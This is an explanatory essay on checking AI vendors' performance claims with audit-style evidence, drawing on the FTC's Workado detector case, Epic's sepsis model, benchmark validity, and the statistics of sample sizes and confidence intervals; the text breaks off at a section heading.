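# Testing as audit evidence: checking that AI systems perform as claimed

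## What counts as audit evidence for a claim about AI

AI auditing means examining an AI system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, against a stated standard. Much of the work starts from a claim, such as a seller's statement that its software is 95 percent accurate, that it treats men and women alike, or that a person reviews every decision. A customer, regulator or judge who has to rely on the claim wants to know whether it is true. Audit evidence is the information an auditor gathers and relies on to answer that question. It comes from tests of the system, documents, interviews and records of use. Financial auditors have detailed rules for judging evidence, and AI auditors borrow much of their vocabulary.

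### The Workado case

Workado, an Arizona company formerly known as Content at Scale AI, sold a tool called the AI Content Detector, which marks each sentence of a text by how likely it is that a program such as ChatGPT wrote it. From November 2022, visitors could try it free, within limits. From September 2023 to August 2024, a $49 monthly subscription removed the limits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, challenged the company's advertising. According to its *Complaint*, Workado advertised 98 percent accuracy, and in places 98.3 percent, on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and told customers that the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

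Workado's product used a free model from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing AI models. Two students in Norway, Sivesind and Winje, had made the model for an undergraduate thesis on spotting machine-written academic text. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The training data included no blog posts or Wikipedia entries, and nothing from Claude, Bard or GPT-4. *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, the students' description of their models, gives the model's accuracy on research abstracts as 98.2 percent.

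Workado advertised the academic result as if it applied to marketing copy. The students had also tested the model on non-academic text and published those results, which were much worse. Their best accuracy on a mix of human and machine-written non-academic text was 74.5 percent, and the model recognised only 53.2 percent of the machine-written passages. Accuracy is the share of all passages, human and machine-written, that the model classified correctly. The second figure, called recall, is the share of machine-written passages it caught. The FTC's press release of April 2025 gave 53 percent as the accuracy on general text, but that figure is the recall. Recall was 99.7 percent on machine-written abstracts and 53.2 percent on machine-written general text.

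Suppose the 74.5 percent overall accuracy and the 53.2 percent accuracy on machine text come from one test set, split evenly between human and machine text (the FTC does not state this). Overall accuracy is then the average of the accuracies on the two halves, so accuracy on human text would be 2 × 74.5 − 53.2, or about 96 percent. Such a detector would rarely mislabel human text but would miss nearly half of the machine text.

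According to the FTC, Workado itself ran no tests on the kind of text its customers submitted. The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has evaluated them. However, the students' page supports the FTC's account of the academic training data and the high score on abstracts.

After a period for public comment the FTC voted 3–0 to make the settlement final, and it issued the FTC's *Decision and Order* on 21 August 2025. The order runs for at least twenty years. Workado may make no claim about how well any of its products detects AI-generated text or images unless the claim is not misleading and the company already holds "competent and reliable evidence" for it. Qualified people must have produced that evidence objectively, by methods that their profession accepts as accurate, and there must be enough of it, of good enough quality and recent enough, by the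 standards of the field. The duty applies afresh each time Workado repeats the claim. The general law on advertising already expects sellers to have support for factual claims, but the order goes further and lists the records that Workado must keep for any test it relies on:

- the test plan, with the reasons for the methods and measures
- the test data, where they came from, and how they divide between the classes (here, human and machine text)
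- any processing of the test data, and how it differs from the processing of the training data
- the steps that kept training data out of the test
- the reasons why the test data suit the uses that the company expects
- the statistical analysis, including early versions

The company must also keep any material that contradicts its claims, including complaints. It must email its subscribers about the settlement and file a sworn compliance report after one year and then annually for three years. Each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088.

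### From an assertion to results in real use

A buyer who sees only a figure such as 98 percent cannot tell whether it rests on the seller's word, years of experience with the product, or something in between.

Workado's advertisement was an assertion. It gave a number that somebody could later check, and "highly accurate" would have been harder to disprove, but a customer still had only the company's word. Auditors are wary of such evidence. New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) publishes a national edition of ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence. Under that edition, *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026), asking people questions is ordinarily not enough to establish that an account contains no material error, meaning one large or serious enough to matter to its readers.

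A demonstration on chosen examples proves that the system can do the job at least sometimes. It cannot show how often, because whoever picks the examples controls the outcome. A detector that catches 53.2 percent of machine-written passages will catch ten or eleven out of twenty on average, and a salesperson who shows only those has a flawless demonstration. Even with machine-written passages picked at random, the detector will catch three in a row about 15 percent of the time. So the viewer has to trust that the presenter chose the examples fairly and that nobody adjusted the system to suit them.

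In its own test, a developer counts results on a defined set of examples instead of choosing which examples to show. Sivesind and Winje scored their model on passages that were not used in training and published both the good and the bad results. Readers of such a test still depend on the developer's choices about data, scoring and what to publish. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, weighed this kind of evidence in *Independent Evaluations*, part of its 2024 report on AI accountability. NTIA credits internal evaluators with better access to the relevant material and, for now, more mature methods. It also expects them to judge more forgivingly than outsiders would, and concludes that self-assessment is unlikely to be sufficient. Forcing firms to publish everything may not solve this problem, as an industry group told NTIA that firms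 would then examine themselves less thoroughly. In Workado's case, the developers were candid, but the seller picked the one flattering number from their results.

An independent tester has no stake in the result, but whether a tester is independent depends on whose claim is being tested. The FTC's press release described the students' results as "independent testing". The students were independent of Workado, but hardly of the model, which was their own thesis project. The FTC cites no test by anyone independent of both the company and the model. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), a research and advocacy group in Washington, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its algorithms to third-party testing, arguing that consumers cannot test such products and that the company had shown it could not be trusted to test them itself. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, another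 group, made the same request. The FTC declined, saying that the order already required sufficient evidence and that independent tests could form part of it.

EPIC has a point, because under the order Workado still makes the first judgment about whether its own evidence is good enough, and the FTC will find a problem only if it checks. Yet third-party testing alone would not have prevented the original error. An outside laboratory that repeated the students' test on research abstracts would have got about 98 percent again. The XRB treats evidence from independent sources as generally more reliable, but adds that an independent source who lacks knowledge of the matter may not be reliable.

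Results from real use show how a product performs on the actual text, patients or streets it is used on. EPIC's letter gives two examples, both from press reports. The hospital-software company Epic (unrelated to EPIC) marketed an algorithm for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as 76 to 83 percent accurate. A later study of 27,000 patients found that it was closer to 63 percent accurate and had missed 67 percent of the patients who developed sepsis. Flock Safety claimed 90 percent accuracy for its gunshot detector, but the reported share of confirmed false positives was 34 percent between February and July 2023. The two gunshot figures are only loosely comparable, because a share of false alarms and an overall accuracy are different measures.

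Field results also have limits. Someone must find out what the right answer was, and for a text detector there may be nobody to ask, because customers often submit an essay when they are unsure who or what wrote it. When a gunshot detector misses a shot, it produces no alert for anyone to review. Field results also arrive only after people have relied on the product.

### The auditors' terms

Most of the definitions come from two standards written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). ISA 500 covers audits of financial statements, so it applies to AI only by analogy. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance on other subjects, which can include a statement about an AI system.

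A *claim* in an AI audit is a statement about what a system does, or about how people built it or supervise it, that someone may want checked. *Criteria* are the standards the examiner uses to judge the claim. Under ISAE 3000, criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and readers of the examiner's report must have access to them. "98 percent accurate" is incomplete because it omits the kind of text the figure applies to.

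ISA 500 defines *audit evidence* as "information used by the auditor in arriving at the conclusions" on which the audit opinion is based. This includes information that supports or contradicts the client. Missing information can also be evidence, as when managers refuse to confirm something in writing. *Sufficiency* is the quantity of evidence. An auditor needs more evidence where the risk of error is higher and less where the evidence is better. *Appropriateness* is the quality of evidence, which depends on its relevance to the claim and its reliability. More evidence may not make up for poor quality. The students' academic test set held 3,000 abstracts, and adding another 30,000 would not have made it relevant to a claim about marketing copy.

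Evidence can also lack relevance in less obvious ways. The XRB gives the example of a company's debts to its suppliers. An auditor who suspects that the company has overstated them can check the debts in the ledger. An auditor who suspects that the company has understated them looks at unpaid invoices and later payments instead, because the missing debts are not in the ledger. Similarly, testing a text detector on human-written essays measures how often it wrongly flags them, but not how often it misses machine-written text, however many essays are used.

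The definition of audit evidence may soon become stricter. In August 2026 the IAASB (2026) proposed a revised ISA 500 with a new definition, which is open for comment until 15 December. A March draft, described in a meeting paper by Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB, 2026), treated information as audit evidence only after the auditor had applied procedures to it, including evaluating its relevance and reliability. Under that definition, an auditor who only copied the 98.2 percent figure from the students' web page would not have audit evidence.

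Engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks that a system meets its stated specification, from *validation*, which checks that it does what its users need in the setting where they use it. The students' model would probably pass verification as a detector of ChatGPT-written abstracts, but it would fail validation as a tool for marketers. NTIA, however, uses "claim validation" for work that many engineers would call verification.

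*Assurance* is the degree of confidence that an independent examiner's conclusion gives the people who rely on it. ISAE 3000 provides for two levels, reasonable and limited. At both levels, the examiner works for the benefit of people other than the party responsible for what is being examined, so a developer's confidence in its own product, even if well founded, is not assurance in this sense.

### The developer's claims and outside criteria

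NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes between judging an AI system by its developer's claims and judging it by other criteria. An examiner checking the claims asks, "Is the AI system performing as claimed with the stated limitations?" Examiners can also set the claims aside and ask, for example, how accurately the system does its job or whether it produces unlawful discrimination.

NTIA sees practical advantages in checking claims, because the work is suited to yes-or-no findings and consumer protection law often provides a remedy when a claim fails the check. Workado is a good example. One organisation, concerned about auditors' liability for false assurance, told NTIA that AI audits should stay as close as possible to a yes-or-no question.

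The drawback is that the developer chooses which claims get tested. If Workado had advertised no accuracy figure, its detector could have worked just as badly and passed any check of its accuracy claims. The advertisements the FTC quotes give no separate rate of false accusations, though the FTC notes that a wrong result could lead to a student being accused of cheating. An examiner with outside criteria could demand that rate anyway, but would then have to defend the criteria. In NTIA's view, what counts as problematic discrimination is a normative question that depends on the law and customs of each field, and where no agreed standard exists, evaluators have to earn trust through their choice of criteria and methods.

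ISAE 3000 distinguishes engagements by who does the measuring. In an *attestation engagement*, somebody else, often the developer, measures and the practitioner examines the result. In a *direct engagement*, the practitioner does the measuring. This division is easy to confuse with NTIA's, which is about where the standard comes from. Either kind of engagement can be used wherever the standard comes from. For example, an auditor can run a new test of a developer's advertised 98 percent, or review the developer's own measurements against a legal limit.

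### Testing the system and examining the organisation

Auditors also look at how an organisation works, including who approves an advertised figure, how staff keep test data apart from training data, and whether anyone repeats the test after an update. NTIA collected suggestions from commenters who wanted evaluations to cover both system performance and processes such as data management and human oversight. Financial auditing makes a similar distinction between a *test of controls*, which checks whether a company's safeguards against error work in practice, and a *substantive procedure*, which looks for the errors themselves.

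Either approach would have revealed a problem with Workado's accuracy claim. An examiner of procedures would have asked to see the company's tests on marketing copy and quickly learned that there were none. That would have been enough to call the claim unsupported, but not to establish the detector's real accuracy. Running a large sample of marketing copy through the detector would have measured its accuracy, but would not have shown how the wrong number got onto the website or whether the company would do any better with its next model.

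Accountants disagree about how far good procedures can replace direct tests. Under the March draft of a companion standard, ISA 330, tests of controls alone could be an appropriate response to some risks. The draft also dropped the existing rule that auditors carry out substantive procedures on every material item, whatever the assessed risk. Staff at the AUASB thought this might be a mistake, because risk assessments may be imperfect and controls can fail. They also noted that US standards keep such a requirement. The argument for direct testing looks even stronger for AI. A second signature on a payment applies directly to the transaction the auditor is checking. A sound development process is much less closely tied to a model's error rate on a particular kind of text, and a team can follow every step and still release a model that does badly on that text.

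Yet a system test depends on procedures too. It covers one version on one date, and running the model cannot confirm everything that makes the result believable. If test passages were in the training data, for example, the score would be too high, and the surest way to find out is to check the developer's records. At the higher level of assurance, ISAE 3000 requires the practitioner to obtain evidence that the relevant controls work whenever other procedures cannot provide enough evidence alone.

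When a claim is about supervision, such as "a person reviews every rejection", test inputs cannot show whether the reviews take place. An auditor can watch the reviewers at work, but the XRB cautions that observation covers only the moment it happens and that people may act differently when watched. Records of past reviews cover a longer period, but even a complete set proves only that somebody opened each case and pressed a button. To learn whether the reviewers catch the system's mistakes, someone has to add known errors to their queue and count how many they stop.

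## Turning a claim into something a test can settle

Workado's "98 percent" claim did not specify the kind of text, the version of the detector, or what counted as a mistake, so an auditor would have had to ask. The parties need to agree on the wording of a claim before testing it. If they leave such questions open until the results are in, whoever dislikes the outcome can say that the test measured something else.

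### Auditable claims and the three verdicts

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, define what the wording has to contain. They write about agents, AI systems that take actions such as sending e-mail, but the definition suits other systems too. A claim is *auditable* when it specifies four things:

- the policy that the system has to meet, and the version of that policy
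- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle the claim, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the decision rule, meaning which findings lead to which verdict

The list adapts a step from ISAE 3000, in which a practitioner checks whether the criteria are suitable and the necessary evidence can be obtained before accepting an engagement. Who writes a record matters because a system's log of its own activity is weaker evidence than a log kept by someone else. The parties fix the decision rule in advance so that nobody can move the threshold after seeing the score.

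A claim such as "our agent is safe" is too vague to meet this definition. A precise claim can also fail it if the auditor can't get the records. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) describe an AI start-up whose licence terms would have barred a prominent law school from any "test or review" of the product. The school got the clause removed in last-minute negotiations. If the clause had stayed, the school could not have audited any claim about how well the product worked there.

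For a claim that every action met a policy, Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish even one violation. It is *supported* if the records can be shown to include every action in scope and all of those actions conform. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it. A lost log is a record-keeping failure, but it does not prove that the system broke the policy.

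The method has not yet been tried on real audits, and it leaves out sampling and materiality. Testing a claim about a rate requires both. A seller who promises 95 percent has conceded some errors, so one error does not disprove the claim, and few auditors have the resources to examine every case.

### A claim about clinic letters

Suppose a seller offers hospitals a tool that condenses the letters specialists send to a patient's general practitioner (GP) after an outpatient appointment. The seller advertises that the tool "summarises clinic letters accurately". One hospital has the tool on trial and wants to know whether the claim is true before it signs a contract.

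The hospital first specifies which product the claim covers. A seller can replace the language model inside a tool, or rewrite the model's instructions, without renaming the tool. The claim therefore has to name a version, such as 4.1, that refers to one particular model with one set of instructions and settings.

The next step is to specify the setting, because letters vary between clinics. A letter from a kidney clinic may list fifteen medicines, while one about a routine heart check may need three lines. The hospital plans to use the tool in its cardiology, diabetes and kidney clinics, so the claim covers typed letters in English from those clinics to GPs. It excludes scanned and handwritten letters. A fixed period, 1 July to 30 September 2026, lets the auditor list every letter the claim covers.

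"Accurately" is harder to make testable. Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, asked 31 Belgian clinicians to check GPT-4o's summaries of 30 real hospital discharge letters that doctors had altered to disguise them. The clinicians sorted faults into missing information, irrelevant detail and hallucinations (statements with no basis in the letter). Missing information was the most common. The medicines section was the weakest and had the most hallucinations. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the error rates are a poor guide to current tools, but the kinds of error are still a useful checklist.

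Counting errors does not measure how dangerous they are. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examines two older models' summaries of 100 emergency visits. The researchers found invented and omitted information but rated the average error as having low potential for harm, so a seller and a critic could both quote the study truthfully. Published error rates also vary widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for this kind of research, cites a review of 30 studies in which the hallucination rate ranged from 1.47 to 61.6 percent. Differences between models and tasks presumably explain part of that range, but readers also need to know what each study counted as an error to interpret its rate.

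The hospital and the seller agree that an error is *clinically significant* if a GP who read only the summary might treat, test, refer or follow up the patient differently than after reading the whole letter, in a way that could cause harm. A wrong dose or a missing instruction to stop a blood thinner qualifies, but a misspelt clinic name does not. Two clinicians judge each summary separately, and a third decides where they disagree, which will happen often. In the Belgian study, the median agreement between pairs of clinicians was 0.36 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

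The seller is willing to promise that 95 percent of summaries will have no error that could harm someone. If the clinics send 2,000 letters a month, that still allows 100 summaries a month with such an error, which may be tolerable if GPs also read the letters and reckless if they don't. A promise that the tool does as well as a doctor would be a different claim, and testing it would require doctors' own summaries for comparison. Meeting that standard wouldn't rule out harmful errors, because a summary can be better than a busy doctor's and still get the dose wrong.

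The claim now reads: *at least 95 percent of summaries contain no clinically significant error*, with these terms attached.

| Element | What the parties agree |
|---|---|
| Product | Version 4.1, with its model, instructions and settings unchanged |
| Setting and letters | Typed English letters to GPs from one hospital's cardiology, diabetes and kidney clinics |
| Period | 1 July to 30 September 2026 |
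| Error | A fault that might lead a GP who read only the summary to act differently, in a way that could cause harm |
| Records and writers | List of all letters sent (hospital); log of summaries with version numbers (seller); score sheets (clinicians whom the auditor appoints) |
| Failed runs | A letter for which the tool produced no summary counts as an error |
| Decision rule | Random sample; supported if the whole 95 percent confidence interval is at or above 95 percent, contradicted if all of it is below, otherwise undecidable |

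The test uses the hospital's own list because the seller's log might omit letters that the tool failed to summarise. Counting those letters as errors prevents the tool from scoring higher by producing no summary for hard letters. A *confidence interval* is a range computed from a sample by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples. The two 95s in the decision rule are unrelated. A separate calculation gives the number of letters the auditor has to sample.

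The new claim is much narrower than the advertisement. Even if the evidence supports it, the hospital learns nothing about handwritten letters, other clinics or version 4.2. Zhao and colleagues accept the same loss of scope in their example, where they narrow "a person approves every external email" to cover only emails with attachments in a single month.

### Rare conditions and misleading accuracy

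The clinic-letter claim is measured by counting summaries with and without a serious error. But for a tool that looks for something rare, the percentage of correct answers can be misleading. Epic's algorithm for predicting sepsis, which EPIC cited to the FTC, is a good example.

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published their test of the algorithm in 2021. Epic had sold it to hundreds of US hospitals. The researchers went back over 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The software had calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes, and the researchers counted any score of 6 or more as an alert. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, about 7 percent. Their published counts fill in this table:

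| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The algorithm was right in 843 + 29,775 = 30,618 stays, so its accuracy was about 80 percent. A device that never gave an alert would have been right in all 35,903 stays without sepsis, for an accuracy of 93 percent, but it would have missed every case of sepsis.

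Recall, the measure on which Workado's detector did badly, shows the problem. The algorithm caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 33 percent, and the silent device would have caught none. *Precision* is the share of alerts that were right, here 843 of 6,971, or 12 percent, so staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. A buyer needs both figures because an alarm that goes off for every patient has perfect recall. Some testers combine the two in an *F1 score*, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls as misses or false alarms increase. The sepsis algorithm scores 0.18 and the silent device scores 0.

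The figures that the press quoted, 76 to 83 percent from Epic and 63 percent from Michigan, are values of a different measure, the *area under the curve* (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not, so guessing earns 50 percent. It is useful for comparing models because it does not depend on the score at which the hospital sets the alert. For the same reason, a ward cannot use it to work out how many cases the alerts will miss. Even the University of Michigan's news article, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, describes the 63 percent as the share of the time that the tool sorted patients correctly, which a reader could easily mistake for accuracy.

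The study also measured whether the alerts added anything to what clinicians already knew. Of the patients with sepsis, the algorithm flagged 183 (7 percent) whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time. This may be the most relevant figure for a hospital deciding whether to buy the algorithm.

### Averages and weak groups

A single figure for all cases can also hide poor performance on one group of cases. Suppose that 80 percent of the clinic letters are routine, and the tool summarises 98 percent of those without a serious error. The other 20 percent change a patient's medicines, and the tool summarises only 83 percent of those without a serious error. The average is 0.8 × 98 + 0.2 × 83 = 95 percent, as the seller promised, even though about one in six summaries of the letters that most need care has a serious error.

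Zhao and colleagues built a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases, for tools that flag AI agents with more access rights than their tasks require. The cases come from six sources. One set of flagging rules had an F1 score of 0.654 overall, but its scores on individual sources ranged from 0.411 to 0.961. Flagging every agent would have scored 0.601 overall, and slightly better than the rules on two of the six sources.

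The remedy is to name the groups that matter before testing and to require a result for each. The hospital would ask for a separate figure for letters that change a medicine. It cannot do this for every group, because each one needs enough letters of its own. An auditor who searches dozens of small groups will also find one that looks bad by chance.

It also matters whether a rate counts items or whole summaries. In the Belgian study, clinicians answered 33 questions about the content of each summary, and 78 percent of the answers were favourable, which is a rate per item. If a summary has 33 items and errors fall on them independently, a tool that gets 99 percent of items right will produce a faultless summary only 72 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 33). To produce faultless summaries 95 percent of the time, it would need to get about 99.8 percent of items right. The real requirement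 is less strict because not every fault is clinically significant, but a seller can always report a higher number by quoting the rate per item.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed mainly about how to define sepsis. According to the university's article, Epic had identified cases from hospitals' billing codes and dated their onset to the moment a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognising patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis. The researchers used a definition closer to the government's and left out scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. Singh thought Epic's definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, but he did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis.

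This is a question of *construct validity*, the extent to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Later evidence suggests that the Michigan objection was a good one. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other outside tests of the algorithm's first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The lowest figure comes from a study of 77,582 hospital stays, in which the AUC was 0.62 when predictions made after doctors had recognised the illness were included and 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they were excluded. The algorithm also performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to a comparison of nine hospitals that the university reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

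Epic released a new version in 2022 and adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. A spokesperson pointed out in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that no definition is universally accepted and that Sepsis-3 did not exist when Epic developed its first model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version in the same systems. Epic's internal tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the study supported the developer's figures.

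Yet a hospital could not simply adopt those numbers, because each health system had first adjusted the model to its own past patients. With the alert set to catch 60 percent of cases, between 13 and 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system, and the score that triggered the alert ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. The Michigan test also had to exclude 30 percent of sepsis cases, because those patients met the definition within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, and the model is unreliable without one. The version also matters, since by Epic's count 95 healthcare organisations used the new model in August 2025 and more than 100 still used the old one.

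Testers have to argue for construct validity claim by claim, because no single calculation can prove it. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) recommends deciding first whether the claim concerns something people can observe directly, such as a wrong dose, or an abstract quality, such as safety or reasoning. The tester then states the claim and looks for evidence that fits it. The further the claim goes beyond what the test counts, the more evidence it needs.

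For the clinic letters, the test should measure whether a GP can rely on a summary. The hospital can argue that its sample includes every type of letter in scope (*content validity*) and that the letters are real ones from the clinics that will use the tool (*ecological validity*). It should also check that the score moves with other signs of reliability and not with irrelevant features. Deschepper and colleagues found some evidence of this kind. Clinicians gave better overall ratings to summaries with more correct content, while layout made no difference. The most direct check would be to give some GPs the summaries and others the full letters, and compare what they decide to do.

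A simpler test would be easier to run but harder to defend. Automatic scores such as ROUGE measure how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Changing "stop warfarin" to "start warfarin" would barely lower such a score, and Deschepper and colleagues cite research showing that these scores match clinicians' judgments poorly. High scores can also come from accidents in the data. On one of the six sources in the access-rights benchmark, a rule that looked only at the order of declarations in the files scored a perfect 1.000, because that order reflected how somebody had built the dataset.

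Researchers who publish benchmarks often leave this argument out. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers, each introducing a new or substantially changed test of language models. They were selected from 46,114 papers presented at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, a language model screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers made the final selection by hand. For each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about what the test was meant to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the conclusions.

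About 78 percent of the papers defined the quality they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 percent estimated uncertainty or ran a statistical test when comparing results, and 53 percent offered evidence for construct validity. These figures are approximate because most papers had one main reviewer, and where two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.52, on a scale similar to the clinicians'). The review also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, which are often the ones cited in advertisements.

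Bean and colleagues explain how a test that looks sound can mislead. The AIME, a school mathematics contest, forbids calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A language model's AIME score would therefore not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. They consider GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, a generally valid test of arithmetic at that level but a less convincing measure of logical reasoning. Test questions that had leaked into training data probably also raised GSM8K scores.

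Their eight recommendations include defining the quality precisely, sampling tasks that represent it, and checking whether errors are failures of that quality or of something else, such as following a format. Draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) follows a similar order. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* puts defining the objectives and selecting the benchmark before running any test. Under NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), an organisation builds a test from its own objectives. This is closer to what the hospital is doing, since no published benchmark covers its letters.

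### When the reference answer is wrong

Most tests compare the system's output with a *reference answer*, which the testers treat as correct. As AI systems get better, a growing share of their apparent mistakes turn out to be errors in the reference answers.

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with solutions, from specialists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The team had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the specialists, the original solutions turned out to contain subtle errors. Once the specialists had corrected these, the model's answer was right in every case. With 50 problems, each faulty solution would have lowered the model's score by two percentage points. After the final runs, the team also found two questions that did not fully specify which conventions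 to use, and it adjusted the marking to accept the alternatives.

Such errors can distort a whole field's view of what AI can do. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists review six well-known physics benchmarks and sort the failures by cause. In a *model error*, the question and reference answer are sound and the model is wrong. In a *grader error*, the model is right but the scoring program marks it wrong. One program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is equal. In a *benchmark error*, the question or its reference answer is defective. On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, the physicists attributed 148 of 152 failures to grader or benchmark errors and the other four to model errors.

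On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by specialists to be very hard, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47 to 79 percent after the review removed defective questions and cut the total from 202 to 116. The number of correct answers went from about 95 to about 91, so the score rose because the total shrank, not because more answers were marked correct. Removing defective questions is reasonable, but on this benchmark and three others, the reviewers examined only questions that the model had failed on every attempt. If a faulty reference answer happened to match the model's own mistake, the question would have stayed in and counted as a success. Chandra and colleagues also describe rechecking only apparent failures, a practice that can raise a score but hardly ever lower it.

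In medicine, the reference answer may depend on what doctors did. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered both cultures and antibiotics, so a case that both the clinicians and the algorithm overlooked would not count as a miss. Having doctors review each record would be more reliable, but hardly practical for 227,091 visits.

The clinic letter summaries are checked against the letters themselves, which contain mistakes. If a specialist dictates "left kidney" but means the right kidney, a tool that repeats "left" summarises the letter correctly but misinforms the GP. The hospital and the seller should agree beforehand that the claim is about faithfulness to the letter, and that errors in the letters will be reported separately. The clinicians scoring the summaries will also make mistakes. If the seller can appeal against summaries the clinicians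 marked as wrong, the auditor should have a random sample of the summaries they passed re-examined just as strictly, and keep both the original and the corrected scores.

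## Deciding how many tests are enough

Suppose the auditor draws 400 letters at random from the hospital's list, and the clinicians find a clinically significant error in 12 of the summaries. The other 388 pass. That is 97 percent, two percentage points more than the seller promised. But a different 400 letters would have given a slightly different result, and the claim covers every letter the clinics sent, including the thousands that nobody checked.

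### 388 passes out of 400

A confidence interval shows how much the luck of the draw could have moved the result. Statisticians have several formulas for percentages. One that works well for rates near 100 percent is the Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of the sample that passed (0.97), n is the sample size (400), and z depends on the confidence level. For a two-sided 95 percent interval, z is 1.96, and the interval runs from 94.8 to 98.3 percent. Part of the interval is below 95 percent, so the claim is undecidable under the rule the parties agreed on.

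The seller might object that only the lower limit matters, because the promise was "at least 95 percent" and the hospital doesn't care whether the tool is better than 98.3 percent. A one-sided bound puts the whole 5 percent risk of error on the lower side. It uses a z of 1.645 and gives a lower bound of 95.3 percent, which supports the claim.

Both calculations are correct, but the hospital would approve a tool whose true rate is exactly 95 percent roughly 2.5 percent of the time with the two-sided interval and 5 percent with the one-sided bound. It could reasonably have agreed to either rule, but only before seeing the score. In this sample, the pass marks for the two rules are one summary apart. With 389 passes the tool would have met the two-sided rule, and with 387 it would have failed the one-sided rule too. Clinicians often disagree about which errors are significant, so one borderline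 judgment could decide the contract.

The result also depends on the formula used for the interval. The simplest textbook interval, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), has a lower limit of 95.3 percent even in its two-sided form, so a seller who preferred it could claim success. It is a poor choice when the pass rate is near 100 percent. After 20 letters with no failures, its width is zero, which wrongly implies that the test has proved the tool perfect. The decision rule should therefore name the formula, the confidence level and whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided.

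### Choosing the sample size

The auditor could have foreseen the problem. Even if the tool's true pass rate is 97 percent, a sample of 400 letters has only about a 46 percent chance of producing the 389 passes that the two-sided rule requires for a "supported" verdict. The table gives the approximate number of letters needed to raise that chance to 80 percent.

| True share without a serious error | Letters needed |
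|---|---|
| 96 percent | 3,500 |
| 97 percent | 810 |
| 98 percent | 330 |
| 99 percent | 160 |

Halving the gap between the true rate and the promised rate roughly quadruples the sample needed. The true rate is unknown in advance, but a pilot with 50 or 100 letters gives a rough estimate. A seller who expects 97 percent could also promise 94 percent and need a much smaller test.

Each group that the parties want to judge separately needs its own sample. If a fifth of the letters change a patient's medicines, the 400 include about 80 of them. To meet the same rule on those letters alone, the tool would have to get all 80 right, because 79 out of 80 gives a lower limit of only 93.3 percent.

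If an auditor responds to an inconclusive result by repeatedly checking another 50 letters and recalculating until the interval no longer includes 95 percent, each extra look raises the risk of a false finding. With five equally spaced looks at the data, a 5 percent risk grows to about 14 percent. Statisticians have methods for testing in stages that set a stricter threshold at each look, but the auditor has to plan the stages before the first one.

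### Letters from the same clinician

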